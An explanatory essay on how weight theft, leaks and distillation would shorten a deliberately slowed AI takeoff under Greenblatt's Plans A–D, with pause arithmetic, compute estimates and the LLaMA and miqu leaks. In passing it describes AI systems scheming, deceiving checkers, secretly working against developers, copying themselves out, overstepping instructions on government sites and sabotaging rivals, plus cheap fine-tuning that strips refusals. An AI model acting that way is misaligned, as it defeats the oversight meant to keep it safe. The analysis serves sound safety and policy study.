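# Model weight theft and leaks as a threat to a deliberately slowed AI takeoff

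## What a slowed takeoff is and what can be stolen from it

Model weight theft means copying a trained AI model's weights without the developer's permission. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Training starts with nearly random numbers and adjusts them over weeks or months, on many thousands of chips, until the model can predict text well, solve problems and write code. The finished weights are stored as a file. At one byte per number, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

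Any company would guard such a file for commercial reasons. Theft matters more to plans in which a careful developer, a government or a group of states deliberately slows the last steps to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly everything) to allow time to make AI systems safe. The leader is the developer that slows down, and its rivals are the developers or states that would overtake it if they could. The leader can slow down without being overtaken because a rival needs months or years to catch up, but a rival with a copy of the leader's model may need much less time.

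### Why takeoff could be fast

Takeoff is the period between AI that can do AI research and superintelligence. The argument that it could be short depends on automated AI research, the stage at which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. A developer at that stage can add researchers by using more chips to run more copies of its model, each of which works day and night and writes code faster than a person. When the copies produce a better model, that model does the next round of research, so each round may take less time than the one before.

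Other factors work against this. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so if a laboratory has ten times as many researchers but no more chips, many of the researchers will be waiting for results. Later discoveries may also be harder to make than earlier ones. Nobody knows how these factors balance, and that uncertainty causes much of the disagreement about the speed of takeoff.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have already begun to automate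 more of the process of building themselves. It is hard to establish how far this has gone, even with good access. METR, an independent testing group, examined confidential evidence inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its evaluators found that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about it.

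### What the extra time is for

A slowed takeoff is a deliberate lengthening of this period. Its proponents want to stop when AI systems are just able to do safety research, set a great many copies to work on it, and hold off building stronger systems until the work is done.

The developer has to judge when to stop. If it stops too early, its models are of little help and research during the following months moves at human speed. Stopping too late risks having models that can deceive the people who check their work or escape their control. The proposal therefore assumes a stage in between, when AI labor is already valuable and people can still contain it. Even then, the systems doing the safety research are not yet known to be safe, so early on people would have to check their work closely and use it first to make the systems more trustworthy.

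In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorted plans of this kind by the political will behind them.

| Plan | Who slows down | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | States, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | Developers, with time that the US government secures | 1 to 3 years |
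| C | One leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Almost nobody; a small team inside a company gets limited computing power for safety | Almost none |

Greenblatt also describes a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are his judgments rather than measurements, but they show how much he thinks time is worth. He still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D.

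In Plan C, the time for slowing down comes directly from the company's lead, meaning the months a rival would need, at its own pace, to reach the leader's present capability. A company six months ahead can stand still for at most six months before someone passes it. Greenblatt's 2025 range for this lead was 2 to 9 months. In a 2026 roadmap for Plan C, he and a co-author assume instead that a competitor will overtake the leader within 1 to 12 months. Both ranges are imprecise, but at the low end of either, losing even a month or two would leave almost no time for the plan.

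### Plan A worked out: AI 2040

The most detailed account of Plan A is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. The group, which had earlier forecast a fast takeoff in *AI 2027*, offers the new scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its timeline, governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

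Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes its main steps. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The forecasters think inspectors could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The two countries move these chips into data centers that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, companies keep training and selling models in these data centers, but they must publish their research ideas and stay under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses AI development at the level of the most gifted humans.

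Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. Nobody has to trust them at first, because guards search people on their way in and out, AI systems from other companies and countries watch every action, and the network links are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Around 2040, once governments are very confident in the result, they reach the handoff, the point at which people let AI systems manage further AI development and its safety. In the scenario, the handoff also gives the AIs the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while people keep control of everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon after.

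Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to stretch the takeoff over fifty years, and the main one is that agreements fall apart. The New START arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The forecasters also calculate that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss would need somewhat more than a decade to reach its own intelligence explosion. And as chips and methods improve, a dangerous model will eventually need so little hardware that nobody could find it.

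Some readers want a far longer stop. The scenario also outlines a "Plan S", which its supporters hope would gain more than 25 years. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a member of the group granted that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. Another commenter objected that controls on giant data centers will fail if researchers can still discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, in which case limits on chips would slow that progress too. If the objection is right, securing model weights protects much less than Plan A needs.

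### Plan C worked out: four phases and a reserve

Plan C involves no treaty. Greenblatt and his co-author describe their roadmap as a very rough draft, and they think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan. They assume that the leading company's management will accept large sacrifices, such as several months of delay, but still leans toward continuing.

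The preparation phase has already begun and lasts until AI speeds up AI research labor about threefold. Overall progress would speed up by less, since labor is only one input. In the next phase, the company keeps building stronger models. By then, a model might be scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own aims) and might be capable enough to do serious damage. The company therefore works both on containing its models and on getting good safety research out of them.

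The third phase is the pause, which by default starts at a threshold that the roadmap labels "Min-H", for minimum handoff. A model reaches Min-H when its general abilities would be enough for a handoff if it were also aligned and the company had made some narrow improvements to its skills. It must at least be able to automate AI research and technical safety work. Min-H measures only capability, so a model can reach it and still be thoroughly untrustworthy. The pause exists to close the gap between capability and trustworthiness.

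The two authors choose this point because AI can help more during a later pause, but the danger grows quickly once models are stronger than Min-H. A company could pause earlier if it had an unusually large lead or if its control methods stopped working before Min-H, although in the second case the authors would accept some extra risk to save time for the later work. Going further before handoff would make sense if the models' own ability was limiting the safety research. They expect that the limit will more often be how fast people can understand and check what the models produce.

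When the pause begins, the leader has the weights of a model that can automate AI research, and it keeps them for months without using them to extend its lead. They would be worth more to a rival than any earlier model's weights, and a rival that copied them would have no obligation to pause.

The last phase comes after the handoff, when the AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions. The company should still have some of its lead by then, because the AIs have to make each new generation as trustworthy as the one before, and the checks this requires take time that a less careful competitor will save. If a rival were close behind, the AIs would have to skip the checks or lose the race, unless they could stall the rival through a deal or sabotage. A company with an eight-month lead might therefore pause for six months, for example, and keep two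 in reserve.

### Slowing in practice

In 2026 companies began to publicly discuss slowing down, and OpenAI tried it twice. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving the AI startup Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI paused training again in September, around the time it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after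 agents probed US government sites*, the company planned to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again. Condon also quotes President Trump, who said the country would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China. Days later OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. These were reactions to particular incidents and warning signs, whereas Plan C calls for a pause that the company plans in advance and starts at a chosen level of capability. In November Pachocki proposed a more lasting arrangement, in which developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, and cross each limit only once they can understand and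 monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. He welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

### Ways out for the weights

Theft here means that an outsider or an insider takes the weights. Its difficulty depends on the developer's security, which the research organization RAND grades from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop the most capable states. A leak occurs when someone makes the weights available by mistake, or when a partner who holds them legitimately breaks the developer's trust. In self-copying, the model copies its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control. An agent that gets out of its test environment and acts on other people's websites, as in the incidents of 2026, has not necessarily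 copied itself, because its weights can stay on the developer's servers.

Some developers deliberately publish their weights for anyone to download, which differs from theft even though a rival gets the same file either way. The developer chooses which model to release and when, and a government planning a slowdown can take the release into account or forbid it. After a theft, the leader may not know for months that its lead has shrunk, and may keep pausing as if it had not.

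### Methods, outputs and access

A rival can also gain a good deal without the weights. Developers keep many of their methods for training and running models unpublished, and employees can pass on these algorithmic secrets from memory. The secrets are valuable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining loss was roughly the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. Anthropic regards such knowledge as worth protecting. When METR published its assessment, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

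A slowdown can create more secrets to steal. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that laboratories could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better ways to train. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call the result an overhang, meaning progress that a developer has discovered but is not using. If someone leaks or steals it, a rival that ignores the limit can apply it at once. They still support a limit because they think the time gained probably outweighs the faster progress that might follow, but they would much prefer one that also restricted work on new algorithms.

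Outputs are what the model produces, such as text, code and research results. Some are valuable in themselves. A rival can also collect them in bulk and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation, which passes on some of the original's ability without its weights. A company that sells public access to its model can limit distillation but not prevent it. If the company keeps a model internal during a pause, rivals have far fewer outputs to collect.

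Access means using the leader's model on the leader's own machines, for instance through a stolen account or an employee who passes requests along. The rival needs no chips of its own to run the model, but it has to stay unnoticed, because the leader can cut off access once it finds out. The leader can't do that if the rival has already copied the model's weights.

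## What stolen weights let a rival skip, and what they do not

A rival that steals the leader's weights gets the result of months of work, but it still has to get the model running on its own chips, remove any safeguards that stand in its way, and run enough copies to speed up its research. A capable thief could probably do the first two within weeks. How many copies it can run depends on its computing power.

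### From a file to a research workforce

Besides the weights, the rival needs code that specifies how to combine them, and serving software that spreads the work over many chips and handles many requests at once. A thief inside the leader's servers might take these too. If not, good engineers could work out much of the model's design from the size and arrangement of the weights, since most large models are built similarly, though an unusual design would take longer.

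A frontier model is also too big for one chip. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario, describes a model of early 2027 with 5 trillion weights, which take up 2.5 terabytes at half a byte each. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 32 of them just to hold this model and more to do anything useful with it. The chips must exchange data constantly, which is harder if they come from different makers. Chinese engineers already have some practice with their own hardware. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, runs on Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip, according to the newsletter AI Central.

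Once the rival has one copy working, it can run more mostly by adding chips. To use the copies as researchers, it also needs tools that let them write and test code, and a system for assigning tasks and checking results. It probably has something like this for its own models, and the stolen model can help improve it. The stolen model could also reproduce some of the leader's unpublished methods if it was trained on the leader's code. In *AI 2027*, such training is part of why the leading company's models are good at AI research.

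### What comes with the file and what stays behind

The rival skips nearly everything that led up to the finished model:

- **Failed experiments.** The leader tried many designs and training methods that did not work.
- **Data work.** Its staff collected and filtered text, paid experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, and built environments in which the model could practice. The company in *AI 2027* spends about $4 billion a year on the demonstrations alone.
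- **The training run.** Besides being long and expensive, this can go wrong. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, counts failed training runs among the setbacks that have cost OpenAI weeks to months.

The rival skips these stages for one model only. It needs its own data, training code, chips and experienced people to build the next one, although the stolen model can do some of the work. A stolen copy normally goes out of date because the leader keeps improving the original. If the leader has paused, the copy stays level with the leader's best model until the pause ends.

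A rival that steals the weights does not get the leader's precautions, which are things the leader's staff and computers do with the model. These include monitoring its behavior, running safety tests, and deploying it to a few users before releasing it more widely. The rival also does not get the leader's decision to wait. In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds that a model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and the company decides not to release it. A thief would not get that finding unless it also stole the test results.

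A rival could rebuild these precautions, and a government that fears losing control of AI has its own reasons to do so. But testing takes time and monitoring takes chips, so a rival that stole the weights to catch up will be reluctant to do either.

### Safeguards and alignment after a theft

Alignment training changes the weights, so a stolen copy at first behaves much as it did for the leader, and refuses the requests it was trained to refuse. Those refusals are a weak barrier against someone who can train the model further. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed almost all refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. A larger model would cost more to retrain, but still very little compared with the original training.

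Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but a thief can put it back with further training. In *AI 2027*, an outside evaluator takes a model whose developer had removed data on biological weapons, trains it on public data about them, and finds that it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. The same model is very hard to trick into giving such help while it runs on the company's servers, where users can only send it requests.

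A thief who wants to use a stolen model for AI research may not have to remove many of its refusals, since most concern things like weapons and hacking. Writing and testing machine learning code is ordinary work for these models.

The effect of theft on the deeper aims of alignment training, such as honesty, is harder to predict. A thoroughly aligned model might detect the theft and refuse to help, but the leader can't count on this, and further training might remove that resistance too. If the alignment training had failed unnoticed, the copy would have the same hidden flaws, and the thief would know less than the leader about how the model was made. Retraining can also add new flaws. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give hostile and deceptive answers to unrelated questions. A thief who hastily removes safeguards could therefore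 end up with a less trustworthy model than the one the leader had paused to study.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

The leak of Meta's LLaMA models shows how quickly people can build on weights they did not train. Meta announced this family of language models in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Within another week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. In mid-March, Stanford researchers turned that version into Alpaca, a model that followed instructions, for less than $600, and hobbyists soon repeated the work on a single consumer graphics card. Alpaca's extra training took three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours. Meta had used about 82,000 chip-hours to train the underlying model, more than 3,000 times as much.

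In the second leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. It was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model, but users converted it into a form they could train further and combined it with other models. Mistral released a stronger model the following month.

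In both cases outsiders quickly made the models cheaper to run and more useful. They did not overtake the leading companies, because training a stronger model from scratch takes far more chips than hobbyists have.

The biggest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which at half a byte each would take up about 33 gigabytes and fit on one H100. The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their current models, but a model with 5 trillion weights, as in *AI 2027*, would be 77 times as large. Hobbyists could not run it on a laptop, but a small group with four or five eight-chip servers might get it working. Running thousands of copies for research would take a data center.

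### How many copies a rival could run

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half for research and training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. On these figures, Chinese companies had about 860,000 in total, or half as many as OpenAI alone.

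The true Chinese total could be much higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents draw 1.9 gigawatts. At that ratio, the restricted chips would equal about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, although some may already be in Epoch's Chinese total and others may have arrived during 2026. Estimates of the US lead also vary. Parrack gives the United States about nine times China's computing power, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at about seven.

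Theft gives the rival the leader's model but does not narrow the gap in computing power between them. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* makes the same point about new methods, which leave a tenfold gap in computing power unchanged if both sides benefit from them equally.

Suppose the leader has OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents and uses 6% of them, the share *AI 2027* assumes, to run copies of its model as researchers. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. *AI 2027*'s figures imply that each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person needs slightly more than one H100-equivalent. At one per copy, the leader can run about 100,000 copies. A rival with fewer chips that uses the same share of them can run proportionally fewer.

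Research speed falls less steeply than the number of copies, because doubling the researchers and experiments less than doubles the speed. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. This speed ratio is roughly the square root of 3.5, and the table applies the same square-root rule to three possible rivals after a theft.

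| Rival | Computing power, relative to the leader | Copies | Research speed, relative to the leader at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese companies' chips at the end of 2025, pooled | 50% | 50,000 | 71% |
| A leading Chinese laboratory, on Parrack's ratio | 29% | 29,000 | 53% |
| A smaller laboratory | 10% | 10,000 | 32% |

The number of copies depends on a guess about how many chips each one needs, and the speeds are extrapolated from a single estimate across a wide range. The rival could also match the leader's number of copies by giving them a bigger share of its chips, but then it would have fewer left for experiments. In *AI 2027*, experiments take up 25% of the leading company's computing power, four times as much as the copies do.

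The theft also speeds up the rival's own research. Suppose the rival's own model makes its work on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the stolen model makes it three times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues give these figures for the leading company's models in early 2026 and early 2027. The theft would then double the rival's speed at this work without any new chips. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the rival can run fewer copies of the model than the leading company can. Overall progress would speed up by even less, because better algorithms account for only about half of it.

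The last column of the table compares the rival with a leader going as fast as it can. A paused leader is not using its extra chips to get ahead, so even the smaller laboratory in the bottom row would gain on it.

China's shortage of chips should last for some years. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, and reports that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. At that ratio, Huawei's target of 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips for the year would equal about 94,000 to 150,000 of Nvidia's best. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it enforces and extends them. A lack of chips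 would therefore hold back a Chinese thief during a pause of a few months, but much less in the later years of a ten-year slowdown.

### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario written in April 2025, contains the best-developed account of a theft like this. In mid-2026, a Chinese company called DeepCent is about six months behind an American one called OpenBrain. China's intelligence agencies think they could steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would tighten its security afterwards. They have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that they may no longer be able to steal.

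They wait for Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. In February 2027, using an insider's administrator access, they copy the weights from 25 servers in 100-gigabyte pieces. The operation takes less than two hours. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, but too late to prevent the theft.

DeepCent now has Agent-2 but struggles to run it well. Its chips are worse on average than OpenBrain's and come from different makers, so its software is slower and fails more often. DeepCent uses Agent-2 to work on these problems and gets much of the know-how that did not come with the stolen file. Within about a month, its data centers run almost as efficiently as the American ones.

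By August 2027, DeepCent has tested Agent-2, put it to work and trained it further, but it is still moving at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has only half the computing power. OpenBrain has also built Agent-3. AI makes DeepCent's work on algorithms 10 times as fast, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. Spies have passed on the design of Agent-3, but OpenBrain has closed many of its fast outside connections, and DeepCent, now two months behind, has to train its own models from then on.

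The scenario gives China more computing power than most 2026 estimates do. It assumes that China has about 12% of the world's total by mid-2026, more than twice Epoch's figure for the end of 2025, although smuggled chips could make up some of the difference. It also gives DeepCent half as much computing power as OpenBrain. A real Chinese project could have matched that ratio at the end of 2025 only by pooling nearly every chip that Chinese companies owned. But the scenario also makes it harder for DeepCent to catch up, because OpenBrain never slows down. If OpenBrain had paused at Agent-2, DeepCent would have had an equally good model within about a month.

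In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, DeepCent steals Agent-2, which is mostly aligned. OpenBrain later builds Agent-4, which secretly works against its developer. A rival that stole Agent-4 would face the same danger.

### States, companies and criminals

A state with large data centers can do the most with stolen weights over a long period. It can order companies to pool their chips, keep the work secret, and ignore foreign courts. China has several sites it could use. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, describes a new cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors. If the cluster only ran models, it could meet 5% to 10% of China's domestic demand for AI output. Huawei's data center in Horinger is one of the largest in the country, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier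 and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips abroad. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Washington and the American AI companies moved in November 2026 to cut off both this supply and smuggled chips.

Another leading American company might have as many chips as the leader, and by the square-root rule it could then do research just as fast. It would also have the staff and software to start quickly. But it would have to hide the theft from its own employees, and if caught, it could be prosecuted and lose its customers. If it was only a few months behind, it might not think the theft was worth the risk. A smaller company would gain a much better model than its own, but would lack the chips to stay at the frontier for long.

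*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, follows RAND in giving a major criminal group up to $1 million and about ten experienced people for an attack, compared with up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people for the most capable states. At around $30,000 for an H100, $1 million would buy 33 chips, barely enough to hold a model of Agent-2's size. Such a group could use a stolen model for fraud, hacking or help with a weapon, but it could not run a research program that threatened the leader's position.

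A thief without enough chips to run the model could still sell the weights to someone who has them, or publish the weights, as happened with LLaMA. If the weights were published, every state and company with enough chips could run the leader's model, including those that had tried and failed to steal it.

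## How a theft changes the time a slowdown buys

How much time a theft takes from a pause depends on when the theft happens, how quickly the rival gets the stolen model working, and how fast the rival advances after that. A simple mathematical model shows how these factors combine. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

### A simple model

Suppose the leader starts its pause with a lead of L months and wants to keep R months in reserve for the period after the handoff. Without a theft, it can pause for L − R months. If a rival steals the weights s months into the pause and needs a months to put them to use, it draws level at month s + a, unless it would have caught up by itself before then. The longest pause that keeps the reserve intact is therefore

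min(L, s + a) − R

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. With a lead of nine months and a reserve of two, the leader can pause for seven months. If the rival steals the weights at month 2 and has the model working at month 3, the seven months become one.

The leader could have achieved even that one month only with hindsight, because it would have had to end the pause before the theft. If it restarts on the day of the theft, it has one month before the rival catches up, which is half the reserve it wanted. However long its lead was, a leader that reacts at once keeps only the time the rival needs to get the model working, which may be just weeks for a capable thief.

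The leader loses the most time if the theft happens early. In this example, the leader would lose no time to a theft at month 8, since the rival would have caught up at month 9 anyway. A copy stolen late in the pause would also include whatever safety training the leader had completed by then, though the rival could undo it. Unfortunately, a pause gives the rival a reason to steal early. The Chinese agencies in *AI 2027* wait for a better model to steal, but if the leader has announced a pause, the rival has little reason to wait because no better model is coming soon.

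### Adding the rival's speed

A rival that has caught up with the leader still has to do more research before it can build something much more dangerous. Suppose the leader would need six months at full pace to reach the danger threshold, and the rival moves at half that pace (v = 0.5). The rival then needs 12 months to get there from the leader's present level. Without the theft, it catches up at month 9 and crosses the threshold at month 21. With the theft, it catches up at month 3 and crosses at month 15.

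The table repeats this for the three rivals whose research speeds the previous section estimated from their chips.

| Rival | Speed, relative to the leader at full pace | Crosses without theft | Crosses after theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese companies' chips, pooled | 71% | Month 17 | Month 11 |
| A leading Chinese laboratory | 53% | Month 20 | Month 14 |
| A smaller laboratory | 32% | Month 28 | Month 22 |

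The theft brings the rival's crossing forward by six months in each case, but a slow rival leaves the leader much more time to respond. If the leader accepts a two-month lead over a half-speed rival, it has to cross the threshold by month 13, so it can wait until month 7 to restart. That is as long as the pause it had planned before the theft, so its advantage in chips has made up for all the lost time.

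This is a risky way to use the advantage, because the leader has to let the rival go ahead for a while. By month 7, the rival has been working for four months and has made as much progress as the leader would in two. The rival has the better model until the leader catches up at month 11, and that model may speed up the rival's research. If the rival moved at three-quarters of the leader's pace instead of half, it would cross at month 11, and the leader would have to restart at month 3 to keep the same margin.

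### When the rival depends on the leader's work

Weak security can also let American companies slow down early while losing almost none of their lead. Greenblatt and his co-author describe this case in their 2026 roadmap for Plan C. If China advances mainly by using leaked American models and methods, it will slow down when the companies do. The two suggest that the companies might then move only as fast as China would by itself, a policy they call "China match". The companies might never stop completely, or they might match China's pace up to Min-H, the level at which Plan C's pause normally begins, and use their lead there.

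Suppose the leader is 12 months from Min-H at full pace. The rival could move at only half that pace on its own, but leaks give it each of the leader's advances six months later. If the leader continues at full pace, it reaches Min-H at month 12 and the rival follows at month 18. If the leader slows to half pace, it arrives at month 24 and the rival at month 30. The leader is six months ahead at Min-H either way, and slowing down gives it an extra year for safety work.

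The policy depends on a good estimate of the rival's own pace. For the first six months, the rival still receives advances that the leader made before slowing down. After that, the rival can go faster than the leader if its own research allows. The next table shows what happens if the leader slows to half pace and its estimate is wrong.

| Rival's own pace, relative to the leader's full pace | Rival reaches Min-H | Leader's lead at Min-H |
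|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | Month 30 | 6 months |
| 60% | Month 26 | 2 months |
| 67% | Month 24 | None |
| 75% | Month 22 | The rival is 2 months ahead |
| 100% | Month 18 | The rival is 6 months ahead |

At 60%, the leader has just enough lead for its reserve and none left for a pause. It still got its extra year, but with weaker models that help less with safety research than a Min-H model would. It could speed up again if it noticed the mistake in time, but noticing would require good intelligence about the rival's unreleased models.

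China match also fails once a stolen model speeds up the rival's own research. *AI 2027* estimates that China could speed up its algorithmic research by nearly 50% by stealing Agent-1, OpenBrain's early-2026 model. Its overall progress would speed up by about half as much, or 25%. That would raise a rival's pace from 50% to about 62% of the leader's and cut the six-month lead in the example to little more than one month. A model that could do most AI research by itself would help the rival far more.

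The policy also assumes that leaks reach the rival after a long delay. If the rival steals the leader's current weights at month 12 and has them working a month later, it will reach Min-H at month 25, one month after the leader, even if its pace stays at 50%. China match is therefore safest while models are still of limited use for research and most leaks involve older methods. As automated AI research gets closer, weak security becomes a reason to expect that slowing down will put the leader's lead at risk.

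### How much of China's progress depends on American work

In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects China to slow down as well, because he thinks its progress largely builds on American progress.

There is some evidence that some AI companies build on their competitors' models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to collect millions of exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Axios also describes a product from the Japanese company Sakana AI that relies on other companies' models without stealing them. It switches between publicly available models, which Sakana says brings it up to the level of Anthropic's Mythos.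 Companies that rely on others' models in these ways will improve more slowly if those models stop improving.

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028 AI leadership* also says that China has stayed close behind the United States through distillation and evasion of export controls. It says that stopping both might give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such measures, and the ChinAI newsletter issue *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as religious doctrine and ignoring evidence against them.

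Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. A gap this small could mean that Chinese laboratories are nearly as fast as American ones, or that they are quick to copy. These explanations have opposite implications for a slowdown, and it may be impossible to tell which is right until the leader slows down. The real gap may also be larger than the gap between published models, because companies keep their strongest models internal for a time.

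The China researcher Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind. He added that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). If he is right, China may be moving toward superintelligence much more slowly than its laboratories could. But a government can change its policy faster than it can build chip factories, and having a stolen model that automates AI research might lead China to do so.

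### Theft from a lone company

The nine-month example above is at the favorable end of Greenblatt's range for Plan C, where a theft shortens the pause the most. A company with a three-month lead and a two-month reserve could pause for only one month, so the same theft at month 2 would not shorten its pause.

The nearest rival limits how long the leader can pause, and that rival may be another American company. If it is four months behind, the leader can pause for two months, again keeping two in reserve. If China steals the weights and catches up with the leader at month 3, the pause falls to one month. The theft shortens the pause by one month instead of six because the American competitor had already ruled out a long pause.

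China match is also hard for a lone company, since a domestic competitor that does not slow down will pass it. According to the roadmap, the policy suits a situation with good domestic coordination, which a company can't bring about by itself.

Plan D has almost no pause for a theft to shorten. The danger is that managers respond to a new competitor by taking back computing power from the small safety team. The team might then have to do the same safety research with 2% of the company's chips instead of 5%. Outsiders might not notice the change, because there would be no official pause to end.

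### Theft from a national effort

A theft can take away much more time under Plan B, which allows one to three years. With a lead of 18 months, in the middle of Anthropic's range, and a reserve of two months, the planned pause is 16 months. If China steals the weights at month 6 and has them working at month 7, the longest pause that keeps the reserve is five months. The theft shortens the pause by 11 months, nearly twice the loss in the Plan C example.

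A government can recover some of this lost time in ways a company can't. In *AI 2027*, the White House makes plans to take over other American companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has 10%. By the square-root rule from the previous section, this would reduce DeepCent's speed from 71% to 45% of OpenBrain's. DeepCent would then need about 13 months instead of eight and a half to match six months of OpenBrain's progress, so the government would gain almost five months. This assumes, optimistically, that OpenBrain could use the new chips at once.

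A government can also make every domestic company slow down together, which removes the main obstacle to China match. Under Plan B, it might therefore make sense for a country with poor security to slow down early, while its models are still worth little to a thief, and improve its security in the meantime.

### Theft under an international agreement

In Plan A's ten-year joint slowdown, theft between the parties matters less than in the other plans, because they work under the same limit and already have models of similar strength. The greater danger is a project outside the limit, run either by a state that never joined or secretly by one of the parties.

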